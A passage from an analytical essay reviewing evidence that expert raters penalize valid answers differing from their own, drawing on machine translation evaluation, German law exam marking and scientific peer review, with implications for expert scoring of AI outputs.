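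Only one translation in each set clearly showed the expected pattern, scoring high against the correction and low against the reference. In the Chinese-English case, the reference itself contained a mistake. In the other, the machine translated "A straightforward man" as *Un hombre sencillo* (a simple man), and the reference was *Un hombre sincero* (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues considered both translations correct. They concluded that there was no significant evidence of reference bias.

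This is good evidence that people judge meaning much better than BLEU does, and that the reference does not dominate their scores. It is weaker evidence about whether raters penalize valid answers. Both sets of translations ran from bad to good, and any two sensible ways of scoring such a mixture will correlate highly. The Chinese-English translations were also mostly poor, with averages below 3 out of 5 in 2016. A penalty of a few points on the good ones could easily go unnoticed in a correlation of 0.885. The researchers also standardized the scores, which would have removed any deduction that fell equally on every translation.

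### Later tests on human raters

A larger dataset supports a moderate effect. *Machine Translation Human Evaluation* (Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, 2018) covers 603 sentences from talks, translated by nine systems from Dutch to German and from Romanian to Italian. Bilingual linguists scored the translations against the source in one condition and against a reference in the other. Professional translators had also corrected every system's output, producing nine corrected versions of each sentence.

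The researchers counted the edits needed to turn each translation into the reference, and the edits needed to turn it into the nearest corrected version. The second count is a better measure of real mistakes. The correlations with human scores are negative because more edits went with lower scores:

| | Raters saw the source | Raters saw the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to match the reference, Dutch-German | −0.19 | −0.36 |
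| Edits to match the reference, Romanian-Italian | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Edits to match the nearest correction, Dutch-German | −0.55 | −0.45 |
| Edits to match the nearest correction, Romanian-Italian | −0.53 | −0.45 |

When raters could see the reference, their scores correlated more strongly with a translation's distance from that reference and less strongly with its real mistakes. Careless rating would have weakened both correlations. If the reference had simply helped raters notice mistakes, it should have strengthened the correlation with mistakes. Bentivogli and colleagues concluded that reference bias affects human raters too, and this seems to be the best evidence for it in translation. However, the correlations don't show how many points a valid translation lost, and the sentences included bad translations as well as good ones.

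*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) examines a case where reference bias might have changed the result behind a claim that machines had matched human translators. At the 2019 WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems, raters scored German-English translations against a human reference, and Facebook's system did about as well as a second human translation. But the system's output was much closer to the reference (a BLEU score of 35.9) than the second human translation was (21.9).

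Toral had two translators rank the machine translation, the reference that had served as the standard, and a second human translation of 317 sentences against the German source, without treating any version as the standard. Both preferred the second human translation to the machine's, one by 46% to 34% and the other by 57% to 35%. They also preferred it to the reference. This is what we would expect if the raters in 2019 had marked down a better translation for being different. But Toral had also replaced crowdworkers and researchers with translators and given them more of the surrounding text. A third rater, who was not a translator, preferred the machine's version by 66% to 19%, so the change of raters could account for much of the difference.

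Even if the penalty is real for single sentences, it may matter little when researchers average over many sentences. *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019) had professional translators score English-German systems both ways, and the two sets of system scores correlated at 0.90. A penalty that falls about equally on all systems would leave their ranking unchanged. But the 95% confidence interval is 0.55 to 0.98, so the penalty could still affect rankings substantially.

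### Automatic metrics and the style of the reference

The effect on automatic metrics is much less controversial. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) argued in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* that standard references cluster around "translationese", language that keeps traces of the source's word order and vocabulary. A system that writes in this style shares more phrases with the reference, so it gets a higher score even if another system's translation is just as accurate and more natural.

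The researchers asked linguists to paraphrase the English-German references from WMT 2019 as much as possible without changing the meaning, then recalculated the BLEU scores of the 22 competing systems. They compared the resulting rankings with those of human raters using Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. Tau was 0.72 with the original references and 0.79 with the paraphrases. For the previous year's systems, it rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

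Freitag and colleagues also compared three versions of a system, two of which used methods known to produce more natural German. Human raters, who saw the English source and no reference, scored both of these higher than the plain version:

| System | Human score | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on existing translations | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
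| With automatic rewriting of its output | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With extra training data made from German text | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

Scoring against the standard reference ranked the worst system first. A developer using it would have rejected both improvements, and Freitag and colleagues wondered whether the field had already discarded good methods for this reason. The order was correct with the paraphrased reference, although gaps of 0.2 points are too small to rely on by themselves.

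Adding a second standard reference did not help much. The two together gave a tau of 0.75 on the 2019 systems, still below that of the single paraphrase, probably because both translators wrote in a similar style.

Human raters also scored the paraphrases themselves a few points lower than the originals (81.8 against 85.3 for one set, 80.8 against 86.7 for the other). These raters had no reference, so closeness to one can't explain the gap. Some paraphrases may have lost meaning, but Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters also give higher scores to translations that follow the source's word order, because these are easier to check. If so, raters can favor a familiar form even without a reference.

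### The dispute in 2026

Systems have since improved so much that the reference is often no longer the better translation. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT campaigns in which annotators marked errors in both the human references and the machine translations. The reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three pairs in 2024. Between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error, depending on the pair. When a system translates better than the reference, some of its differences from the reference will be improvements, and a metric that rewards closeness to the reference will penalize them.

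In *StalePO* (2026), the references for English-Hindi translation were human corrections of an older system's output, and they kept much of that system's wording. Newer methods that translated better got worse scores on reference-based metrics because their output differed more from those references.

In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (August 2026) object on principle to scoring translations against references. They argue that a translation is accurate if it preserves the meaning of the source, and that a reference is only one person's version of that meaning. In "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", for instance, "his" could refer to either man. The translator writing the reference may have to choose one, and a metric that relies on that reference may then penalize a translation that chooses the other or keeps the ambiguity.

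Some newer metrics take both the source and the reference as input. To find out which matters more, Gain and colleagues took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated sentence. For the metric COMET, a wrong source lowered the average score from 0.88 to 0.84, while a wrong reference lowered it to 0.45, a drop about ten times as large. A wrong reference had 1.5 times the effect of a wrong source on XCOMET-XXL and 1.34 times the effect on MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL, but for translations out of English, the two swaps affected MetricX about equally.

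These figures measure how much a metric relies on the reference, but because the substituted references belonged to other sentences, they don't show how much a valid translation's score drops when the reference is a different valid translation. A metric's scores could change sharply with an unrelated reference and still be similar for two good paraphrases.

There is also a practical case for references. *In the Blind* (2026) notes that in a 2025 WMT comparison, reference-based metrics were among those that agreed best with human judgments. But in discussing LLM judges, Gain and colleagues argue, I think rightly, that closeness to a reference can predict human scores well on average and still fail where a good translation departs from it. They would keep references as supporting evidence but base the final judgment on the source text.

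None of this settles the argument about human raters. Gain and colleagues present the 2016 and 2017 papers as conflicting, while Kim and colleagues mistakenly say the 2017 paper extends the earlier finding. Neither group repeated the experiment on people. On this evidence, human raters probably have some reference bias, with a much smaller effect than the one on BLEU.

### Being given a reference and having one's own

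An important difference between these raters and expert raters of AI outputs is that these raters were given a reference and, in most of the experiments, told to judge by it. Doctor A starts with their own answer, a calcium channel blocker, but nobody has told them to treat it as the standard. Doctor A can also check the ACE inhibitor plan against the patient's case, much as a bilingual rater can check a translation against its source.

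*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) had bilingual raters compare translations with the source to avoid reference bias, and *To Ship or Not to Ship* (2021) describes the same method as eliminating the bias "by design". The method does eliminate bias from a written reference, but a bilingual rater who reads the source may think of a translation before reading the machine's, and then judge the machine's against it.

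The 2016 experiment had only five bilingual raters, too few to show whether each judged against a translation of their own. If they had, they should have agreed about as little as raters given different references. Their weighted kappa was close to that group's (0.336 against 0.330), but their ordinary kappa was closer to that of raters who shared a reference (0.190 against 0.197).

Experts might penalize answers that differ from their own more heavily than raters did in any of the translation experiments, because experts know the reasons for their answer and may feel committed to it. They might also penalize such answers less, because they can recognize valid alternatives that a rater with only one reference sentence cannot.

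## Evidence from essay and exam marking

Exam markers do much the same work as expert raters of AI outputs. They read a long answer, judge it against some idea of a good one, and score it. Unlike many of the translation raters, they usually know enough to judge an answer without a reference.

According to Chance's *The Grabovsky Curve*, early twentieth-century examiners often found that scores for a single essay varied about as much between raters as scores did between examinees. The psychometrician Darrell Bock found the same about ninety years later in a California exam for teachers. The reasons for the differences between raters are much less clear.

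### How far markers differ

In *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton asked 53 readers to grade 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives, and they graded as they saw fit on a nine-grade scale. Every paper got at least five different grades, and 94% got at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was .31.

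The researchers then looked for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together, and found five "schools of thought". One cared most about ideas, while the others gave more weight to organization, mechanics, wording or personal flavor. These schools accounted for most of the systematic differences in standards, but more than half of the total variation in grades was random or specific to one reader. The schools did not simply follow profession, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

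A school of thought resembles a shared ideal answer, but marking according to one isn't quite reference bias. A reader who cares about spelling will mark down a badly spelled essay whatever approach it takes, and the dispute is over how much spelling should count. The groups may also be less reliable than they look. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, had applied a similar method to 20 readers of 38 essays. They found considerable agreement and only three weak groups, which they thought might be due to chance.

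Agreement was higher when the markers shared a profession and the question was narrower. In *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (1968), Klein and Hart put the same one-hour question into the final Contracts exams of 16 US law schools. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and every professor graded all 80 on a five-point scale. Nagl puts the reliability of these grades at .58 for one professor and .96 for the average of the panel. The single-professor figure is close to the .63 he reports for reviewers in the German legal benchmark BenGER.

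Nagl puts the number of professors at 17, but Klein and Hart's summary implies 16, one for each school. The two reliability figures can't settle the matter. The usual formula for the reliability of an average of k graders is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r),

where r is the reliability of a single grader. With r at .58, it gives .957 for 16 graders and .959 for 17, so either number fits the reported .96.

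A reliability of .96 means that a second panel like this one would rank the essays in nearly the same order, but that order could still be wrong. The professors' average grades correlated .56 with the length of the answers and .63 with the average grades of two laymen. Longer answers may well have contained more law, but the panel would have been just as reliable if all the professors had rewarded length for its own sake.

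### The German law scripts

The most detailed figures come from a German experiment reported in Hufeld's *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("every marking, a different grade"). Hufeld had 23 people mark answers to a practice exam in administrative law for third-semester students in Munich. Each person marked ten of the 15 scripts, so every script got 15 or 16 marks. The markers all received the facts of the case and a proposed solution, and Hufeld asked them to mark as they normally would.

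German law exams are marked from 0 to 18, with a pass mark of 4. The highest and lowest marks for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. One script received marks ranging from 4 to 14. Four scripts had a failing average, but 27 of their 61 marks were passes.

The 6.47-point gap between the highest and lowest mark overstates the risk to an individual student, because that gap grows with the number of markers. The standard deviation of the marks for a script averaged 1.85 points. If marks follow a normal distribution, two markers picked at random would differ by about two points on average. Under Bavaria's state exam rules, examiners' marks are averaged if they differ by two points, and a third examiner steps in if they differ by three or more. Hufeld warns against applying his results to the state exam, where markers have more experience. Some of his markers had never marked before, as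 is common for beginners' exams.

Hufeld published every mark, so we can work out how much of the disagreement was severity. Each of three groups of markers marked its own set of ten scripts. Within a group, a marker's severity shows up as a high or low average across all ten. In one group, for example, the most lenient marker averaged 8.4 and the strictest 4.7. After allowing for these averages and for the average of each script, what remains is specific to a particular marker's view of a particular script. The variances, in squared points, come out as follows:

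| | Differences in severity | Specific to marker and script |
|---|---|---|
| First group (8 markers) | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Second group (8 markers) | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Third group (7 markers) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Severity accounts for roughly 30% of the disagreement over a script, and the other 70% is specific to the script. Hufeld noticed the same thing in individual cases. One marker gave one script 15 points, more than anyone else did, but gave another 2 points, the lowest mark it received.

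### How much of this could be reference bias

If markers hold different ideal answers and penalize departures from them, the penalties will add to the script-specific variance, so the table puts a rough ceiling on their size. If half the markers took L points off every script for departing from their ideal answer, and the other half took off nothing, the penalties would create a variance of L²/4. The script-specific variance averages about 2.4, so L would be about 3 points if penalties produced all of it, and about 2.2 points if half of it were noise.

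The true figure is probably much lower, because many other things contribute to this variance. Hufeld lists four possible causes, none of which he tested: the marker's mood, the time of day, the script's place in the pile and the mark given to the previous script. He also points out that lawyers have no agreed definition of legal skill, or of what separates an adequate script from a good one. Two markers could agree that an answer is valid and still disagree about how good it is. No marker marked the same script twice, so we can't estimate noise from the data.

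However, the spread doesn't include any penalty that the markers share, and all 23 had the same proposed solution. It therefore puts an upper limit only on the part of reference bias that varies between markers.

This matters for studies that treat a narrower spread of marks as an improvement. *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, 2025) compared German law marking with and without a scheme that sets out the points for each part of the solution, and concluded that marking with such a scheme is more objective. Nagl reports that the spread was 5.25 points in the group without the scheme and 2.94 in the group with it. Nagl also reports that agreement among three examiners of Thai bar essays was .36 overall and .75 where the marking rules were explicit, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

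Explicit rules help markers agree, but agreement can rise while the treatment of valid alternatives gets worse. Suppose three markers give a sound script 6, 9 and 12 points. They then receive a marking scheme that awards no points for the script's approach, and by following it they all give the script 6. The markers now agree completely, but the script's average mark has fallen from 9 to 6. It is unknown whether this happened to any script in these studies, because the reported figures don't separate scripts by approach.

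### When the marker disagrees with the essay

Researchers can look for bias more directly with political essays, because an essay can argue well for a position the marker rejects. They can keep the quality of the argument the same and vary only whether the marker agrees with its conclusion.

Outside the classroom, such experiments find a clear effect. Ditto, Liu and colleagues pooled 51 experiments with more than 18,000 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Comparison of Partisan Bias in Liberals and Conservatives*. Both liberals and conservatives rated otherwise identical information as more valid when it supported their own politics, and to about the same degree, so the quality of the information can't explain the difference in ratings. The result may not apply to markers, who have a duty to be fair that most readers of political claims don't have.

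Musgrave and Rom (2015), in *Fair and Balanced?*, had teaching assistants grade anonymous essays by political science undergraduates and found no evidence of partisan bias in the grades. A null result in one experiment can't exclude a small effect, but it counts against the idea that graders routinely punish students for their politics. It also shows that a bias people have when reacting to political claims need not carry over to grading.

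Studies of ordinary course grades are harder to interpret. Inside Higher Ed reported on research by the sociologist Markus Kemmelmeier and two colleagues, who found no widespread relationship between students' political views and their grades, though liberal students seemed to get lower grades in some disciplines that conservative students favor. Bias could explain those lower grades, but so could less interest or weaker preparation among the liberal students who chose those courses. Where no relationship appeared, a difference in ability could have offset a real penalty.

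In *Partisan Grading*, Bar and Zussman (2012) used voter registration records to identify the party of professors at an elite US university, then compared their grading. Compared with Democratic professors, Republican professors were associated with a less equal distribution of grades and with lower grades for Black students relative to white students. Bar and Zussman did not test how professors responded to an essay's position, so their findings are not evidence that graders penalize a viewpoint.

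This evidence doesn't settle whether experts penalize answers over professional disagreements. Teachers know that people may accuse them of political bias, so a teacher who dislikes an essay's politics has an obvious reason to check the grade. Doctor A, who prefers calcium channel blockers, gets no such warning when a plan uses an ACE inhibitor, because the preference feels like medical knowledge. That would make reference bias harder to correct than political bias. But people care much more about their politics than about most technical choices, so experts may feel less impulse to penalize a technical choice they disagree with. Null results on politics are only mildly reassuring about markers' ability to be fair.

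Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, found that the 1968 law essays with high grades tended to argue both sides of an issue while pushing strongly for one conclusion. This is weak evidence about how graders treat contested questions. The professors may have rewarded good argument without insisting on their own conclusion, or they may have looked for their preferred argument, which an essay that argues both sides would contain whichever side they favored.

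### The German rule on defensible answers

Under German law, an examiner who marks a valid answer wrong makes a legal error. Nagl traces this rule to two Federal Constitutional Court decisions of April 17, 1991. State exams control entry to professions such as law, so the constitutional right to choose an occupation limits how examiners may mark them. That limit is the basis of answer latitude, which protects any defensible solution that the candidate argues consistently and with weighty reasons. One of the decisions concerned multiple-choice exams, which are marked only against an answer key, so examiners normally have no reason to consider whether another answer might also be right.

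Suppose the solution sheet for an exam case concludes that a buyer may withdraw from a contract, and a candidate argues that the buyer may not, following a view that some legal scholars defend. An examiner would break the rule by marking this conclusion wrong, but could accept it as defensible and still give the script 9 points instead of 12 because the candidate ignored the main counterargument.

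Courts also review these two judgments differently. If a candidate challenges an exam result, the court fully reviews whether the examiner marked a defensible answer as wrong. It leaves judgments about persuasiveness, structure and consistency mostly to the examiner, checking only whether the examiner read the script completely and correctly, applied the same standards to every script, and avoided contradictions and improper considerations.

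So the law protects candidates well against the crudest form of reference bias, in which the marker treats "different" as "wrong", but much less well against a subtler form. An examiner who dislikes the candidate's conclusion may find the argument for it less persuasive than an equally good argument for the conclusion on the sheet, and take off three points in the sincere belief that the argument is weak. A court would have little basis for overruling the mark, and the candidate would have trouble showing that the examiner had acted improperly.

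### One departure, counted once

A related rule covers the consequences of a mistake. In a long legal solution, an early decision determines which issues arise later and how the candidate must handle them. If that decision is wrong, much of what follows will differ from the solution sheet, even if the candidate reasons perfectly from then on. German lawyers call this a follow-on error (*Folgefehler*). Nagl cites a 2018 case about the second state law exam, in which the administrative court in Braunschweig held that an examiner may not penalize the same error again in later steps. In 2024, the administrative court in Lüneburg left it to the examiner to decide how much weight a follow-on error should still have.

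The reasoning also applies when the early decision is valid. A plan that starts a patient on an ACE inhibitor should include blood tests for kidney function and potassium, which calcium channel blockers don't require. It will also include a warning about a cough instead of swollen ankles. A doctor who checks it line by line against a calcium channel blocker plan could count the drug, the tests and the warning as three differences, but all three come from the choice of drug, and the tests and the warning are correct for that drug.

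In the formula for scores, distance then grows with the number of later steps that depend on the choice. If a rater takes off one point for each visible difference, the plan loses three points for one valid decision. Longer outputs are more exposed to this because more of their later steps can depend on an earlier choice. Under the German rule, the rater would judge the later steps by the drug that the plan actually chose. Rubric designers would need to work out how a written marking scheme can do this without making more points available on one path than on another.

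### Answers that are not on the sheet

Examiners still need a procedure for valid answers that nobody foresaw. Goethe University Frankfurt's *Korrekturleitfaden*, a guide for markers of law exams, tells them not to follow the solution sketch rigidly, because it often contains only one possible path and a well-reasoned solution can earn a good grade without matching it. If the sketch leaves out an alternative, or many students have taken one, the guide recommends asking whoever set the exam how to mark it. This advice suggests a concern about rigid marking, but it doesn't show how often markers do it.

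Examiners can still depart from a point scheme. Nagl cites a 2014 decision by Germany's Federal Fiscal Court, in a case about the tax adviser exam, that treated such a scheme as an aid and not as a binding rule. An examiner can therefore credit a valid answer that nobody foresaw, but two examiners can also mark the same answer differently, which brings back some of the spread that the scheme was meant to reduce.

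British exam boards try to settle these cases collectively. AQA, one of the boards that set school exams in England, has its examiners look through some scripts before marking begins. At a standardization meeting, they discuss answers the mark scheme doesn't cover and decide how to treat them, and the final scheme includes any changes. An examiner who finds an unusual answer after the meeting has to refer it to a senior examiner.

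Under both procedures, a marker does not decide alone whether an unlisted answer deserves credit. Under the British one, later candidates who give the same answer should also get the same credit. But both procedures work only if the marker notices that the answer might be valid, because a marker who takes it for a mistake will not refer it to anyone. Even when the marker does refer it, the senior examiner may have written the solution sheet and may have the same ideal answer in mind as the marker.

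The size of the penalty in exam marking has not been measured. The studies of spread did not give markers different solutions, and the studies of political bias did not cover professional answers. Exam scripts would be good material for measuring it. Investigators could choose a case with two defensible outcomes, write an equally careful solution sheet for each, and give each sheet to half of the markers, much as translation researchers did with references.

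## Evidence from peer review of papers and grants

Peer review is a closer match for expert scoring of AI outputs than translation or exam marking. Exam markers usually have a solution sheet, but scientists who review journal papers and grant proposals don't, and they mostly review work in fields where they do research themselves. A reviewer can often think of another way to run the same study, and may have good reasons to prefer it.

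Several easily confused preferences could lower a reviewer's score for good work. A reviewer may favor work from their own school of thought, meaning researchers who share their views on disputed questions. They may also distrust novelty, meaning work unlike anything already in the field. And they may prefer the method or conclusion they would have chosen themselves.

Only this preference for one's own solution closely matches reference bias. Doctor A's deduction for the ACE inhibitor plan, for example, needn't involve a bias about schools or novelty, because the drug isn't novel and colleagues from the same school may prescribe it. The experiments on peer review mostly concern schools and novelty, so they are only indirect evidence about reference bias.

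### One manuscript with opposite results

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. Behaviorists, who used rewards to change behavior, mostly denied that it does. For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney wrote up a fictitious experiment on the question and sent it to 75 people who had reviewed for a behaviorist journal.

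In one version, the results supported the behaviorists. In another, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two groups of children, so the results were just as clear but pointed the other way. Other reviewers received no results at all, or mixed results with a discussion that argued for one side. The introduction and methods were always the same. Mahoney got 67 reviews back, with these average ratings on a scale from 0 to 6:

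| Version | Methods | Contribution | Recommendation | Reviewers who noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results supported behaviorists | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results contradicted behaviorists | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, favorable discussion | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, unfavorable discussion | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

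The last column concerns a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. The methods section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Of the 14 reviewers who read contrary results, 10 noticed the mistake, compared with 3 of the 12 who read supportive results.

Reviewers who noticed the mistake were right to take points off, but it was unfair to look harder for mistakes in some papers than in others. Doctor A might likewise spot a missing follow-up appointment in the ACE inhibitor plan and overlook the same omission in the other plan. Every deduction would then be correct, so asking Doctor A to justify the score wouldn't reveal the bias. Closer scrutiny can't be the whole explanation, though, because only 11 of the 27 reviewers who were given mixed results noticed the mistake, yet as a group those 27 gave the lowest recommendations.

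Reviewers who saw no results rated the manuscript about as favorably as those who saw supportive ones. This suggests that reviewers lowered their ratings for contrary results rather than raising them for supportive ones. But the reviewers who saw no results were judging an incomplete paper, and one of them thought that only a result against the behaviorists would be worth publishing.

The study's main weakness is that Mahoney inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they worked for and included no critics of behaviorism. If critics had preferred the opposite version, the case for a bias toward one's own school would be much stronger. The reviewers also overestimated how widely others shared their standards. They expected an intraclass correlation of .72 between their recommendations and other reviewers', but the actual correlation was .30.

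EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes a larger experiment that found a similar difference in scrutiny. Emerson, Warme and colleagues sent 210 reviewers for two orthopedics journals one of two versions of a clinical trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked better or made no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version, gave its methods lower scores and were less likely to recommend it. However, these reviewers favored a positive finding, whatever their own theory. A later preregistered experiment with dummy submissions also tested for a preference for significant results. According to the magazine Discover, earlier studies of this kind had generally found larger effects.

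### When doubt about a conclusion is reasonable

Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000) varied the treatment instead of the result. They wrote two versions of a short report on treating obesity, differing only in whether the treatment was conventional or unconventional. In *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies?*, Ernst explains that they expected reviewers to be more critical of the unconventional version. Researchers in alternative medicine had complained that journals reject even their rigorous work, and Times Higher Education judged that the results seemed, at first reading, to support this complaint.

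In a letter titled *Biased Reviewers?* (Green), a critic asked whether there was any scientific reason to think the unconventional treatment could work against obesity. If there wasn't, reviewers had grounds to doubt the finding, because a positive result from a single trial of an implausible treatment is more likely to be a fluke than one from an equally good trial of a plausible treatment. That would justify less confidence in the conclusion, but not a lower score for the methods, which were the same. The experiment is also weak evidence about how reviewers treat valid answers, because they may not have considered the unconventional treatment valid.

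### Work near the reviewer's field, and work that is new to everyone

Reviewers may also react differently to work in their own field, whatever its conclusions. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, using a competition for research ideas about hormone-related diseases at a US medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers, some of whom had never published on these diseases, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. The researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 10 for its likely impact without knowing who had written it.

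Medical librarians index research with keywords from a standard list. The team measured the distance between a proposal and its evaluator by comparing the proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. They defined novelty as the share of keyword pairs in the proposal that had not appeared together in any earlier paper in PubMed, a database of medical research. Only distance depends on the evaluator. A routine diabetes study is close to a diabetes researcher's work and far from a heart surgeon's, but it isn't novel in either case.

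Evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own work, scoring the nearest about 0.9 points lower than the most distant, after adjustment for each evaluator's severity and each proposal's average score. Because evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, differences in quality can't explain this. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, in an analysis of the 689 scores for which the team had enough background information. The top fifth for novelty accounted for most of the drop, and at low levels a little more novelty raised scores. The team couldn't assign novelty at random, and Boudreau and colleagues accept that highly novel ideas may really have poorer prospects.

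The researchers think specialists were harsher because they noticed more flaws. When the researchers ranked the proposals using only the nearest evaluators' scores, proposals moved about 32 places on average. But the researchers had no independent measure of quality, so the specialists may have been more accurate or simply stricter.

Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, found the same pattern in ordinary grant review, where reviewers knew the applicants' names. They analyzed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications. Reviewers who rated their own expertise highest were 0.84 points harsher, on a five-point scale, than those who rated it lowest. Reviewers were not assigned at random, and nearly all had some relevant expertise, but the result is more credible because it agrees with the experiment.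 The link between expertise and harshness was weaker for senior reviewers and senior applicants, perhaps because reviewers gave weight to an applicant's record.

For AI evaluation, this suggests that a heart specialist would score both blood pressure plans lower than a skin specialist would. That would be greater severity within the rater's own subject, not reference bias. Boudreau's distance from a field also differs from the scoring formula's distance to an ideal answer, because two diabetes researchers can share nearly all their keywords and still disagree about how to treat a patient.

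If every rater marks an answer down because it seems strange, averaging more raters' scores won't remove the penalty. But most valid answers that an expert rater wouldn't have given are familiar alternatives, such as a second standard drug. The novelty result probably applies less to them than to unusual model outputs.

### Reviewers who are close to the author

Results change when closeness means a connection to the author. Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, studied 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid, not whether it is important or original. The team measured closeness by steps in a network of co-authors. A reviewer who had written a paper with one of the manuscript's authors was one step away, and a co-author's co-author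 was two steps away.

They compared reviewers of the same manuscript and found that each step closer raised the score by about 0.11 points on a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept). By their model's estimate, the closest reviewers recommended rejection 7.1% of the time and the most distant 20.4%. A manuscript's quality can't explain differences between reviews of it, but closeness and the reviewer characteristics in the model together accounted for less than 1% of those differences.

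Favors to friends are an obvious explanation. Teplitskiy and colleagues think schools of thought are more important, partly because the journal accepts about 70% of submissions, which gives reviewers little reason to compete. They also point out that co-authors' co-authors, who have little to gain from a favor, still rated papers more favorably than more distant reviewers did. But that difference was only about 0.09 points, compared with 0.14 between co-authors and co-authors' co-authors. Favors could account for much of the larger difference.

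Authors could also nominate reviewers at the time, and they had nominated more than half of the reviewers who were their co-authors. Authors presumably choose people who like their work. This fits the idea of a school of thought, but it makes it hard to tell whether closeness itself raised the scores. The team did not measure reviewers' beliefs, and could not tell whether close reviewers scored too high or distant ones too low.

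Two studies cited by Teplitskiy and colleagues make the explanation more plausible. In Michèle Lamont's research on funding decisions, a panel member admitted that excellence is in some ways "what looks most like you". In a case study of continental drift, geologists knew the same evidence, but how much they trusted it depended on the region they studied. Experts can thus favor a view because of what they have seen in their own work, without intending to help anyone.

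### Separating bias from better information

A reviewer who favors related work may simply know more about it. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tried to separate these explanations at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The method depends on comparing how committees treat weak and strong applications. Some invented chances of funding show the idea:

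| Committee | Weak application | Strong application |
|---|---|---|
| No related reviewers | 14% | 26% |
| Related reviewers, only better informed | 8% | 32% |
| Related reviewers, only biased in favor | 18% | 30% |
| Related reviewers, both | 12% | 36% |

Better-informed reviewers help strong applications and hurt weak ones, while favorable bias helps both. A researcher who knows each application's quality can therefore estimate the two effects separately.

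An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), explains how to estimate the quality of applications, even those the NIH rejected. Applicants often publish the proposed work even without a grant, because they have nearly finished it when they apply. Li matched almost 100,000 applications to articles the applicants published too soon after the review for a grant to have helped, and used citations to those articles to measure quality.

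Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Since good scientists get more citations, Li compared applicants in the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members. Some of those members were permanent and had more influence on the committee, and others were temporary. The method requires that applicants with the same number of related reviewers be of similar quality, regardless of how many of those reviewers were permanent, and the appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* reports that they were.

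Li found both effects. In the 2013 draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, and Teplitskiy and colleagues cite 2.2% from the published version. Committees with related permanent members also distinguished better between strong and weak applications. The American Economic Association's article about the study, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), reports Li's estimate that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. According to the published paper, the advantage of keeping them is weak.

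Citations are an imperfect measure of quality here because they reflect what other scientists found useful, and those scientists may share the reviewers' tastes. If a committee and the wider field both overvalue one approach, some of what looks like better information will be that shared preference. The draft quotes a reviewer on how specialists may think: "if you're not doing neurotoxicology, you're not doing interesting science."

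### Strict and partial at the same time

Li's committees favored applicants whose work was related to their members' own, while the specialists in the other two grant studies were harsher on work close to theirs. Boudreau and colleagues note that their evaluators worked alone and didn't know who the applicants were, while NIH committees know the applicants and discuss applications together. Knowing the applicants' names can't alone explain the difference, because Gallo's reviewers knew them too. Discussion might explain it, since a permanent committee member can argue for an applicant.

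The measures also differ. Boudreau and Gallo measured whether a reviewer knew the subject, while Li measured whether a reviewer had cited the applicant. Scientists often cite work because they rely on it, so citation is probably closer to agreement than a shared subject is. Experts could then be strict with everything in their specialty but less strict with the approaches they use themselves. In the scoring formula, both c and L would be above zero. None of these three studies tested this explanation by measuring subject, personal connection and agreement together.

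If it is right, developers who hire specialists to score AI outputs will detect errors better, but the scores will be lower overall and will somewhat favor the specialists' own approaches. Pairwise comparisons would remove the effect of strictness but not the favoritism. Li's results are a reason not to replace the specialists with generalists, who might be less partial but would miss more. The favoritism may also be weaker than in grant review, because a model's treatment plan doesn't compete for the rater's funding or come from a former colleague, though a rater's trust in a familiar method doesn't depend on either.

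### Do specialists agree with one another?

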